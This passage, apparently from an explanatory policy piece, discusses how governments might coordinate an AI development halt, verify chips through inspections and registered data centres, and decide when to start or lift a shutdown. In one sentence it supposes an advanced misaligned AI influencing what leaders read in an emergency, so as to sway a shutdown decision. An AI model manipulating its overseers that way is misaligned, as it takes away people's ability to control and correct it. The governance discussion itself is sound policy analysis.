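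Buterin's all-or-nothing rule has an advantage between countries that it lacks within one, because a government that withheld its signature would also stop its own industrial AI and so would have less reason to use the power against a rival. Each side would still need to believe that the other was not hiding chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Barnett and colleagues suggest moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, which would make inspection easier and leave fewer machines beyond the reach of a shutdown order.

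The timing of a shutdown would matter as much as who had the authority to order it. Barnett and colleagues describe one plan for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Those leaders would have to decide in an emergency, possibly while a capable AI influenced what they read. MIRI would prefer to act earlier, because a catastrophe may come without warning. If governments halted development before anyone had built a misaligned AI capable of manipulating them, they would have to resist pressure only from companies, voters and other governments.

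They would also be giving up the benefits of more advanced AI on weaker evidence, which is a lot to ask of any government. Somebody would eventually have to decide when to end the halt. Pressure to end it would probably grow every year as chips and methods improved, so the rule for lifting the halt would need at least as much care as the rule for starting it.
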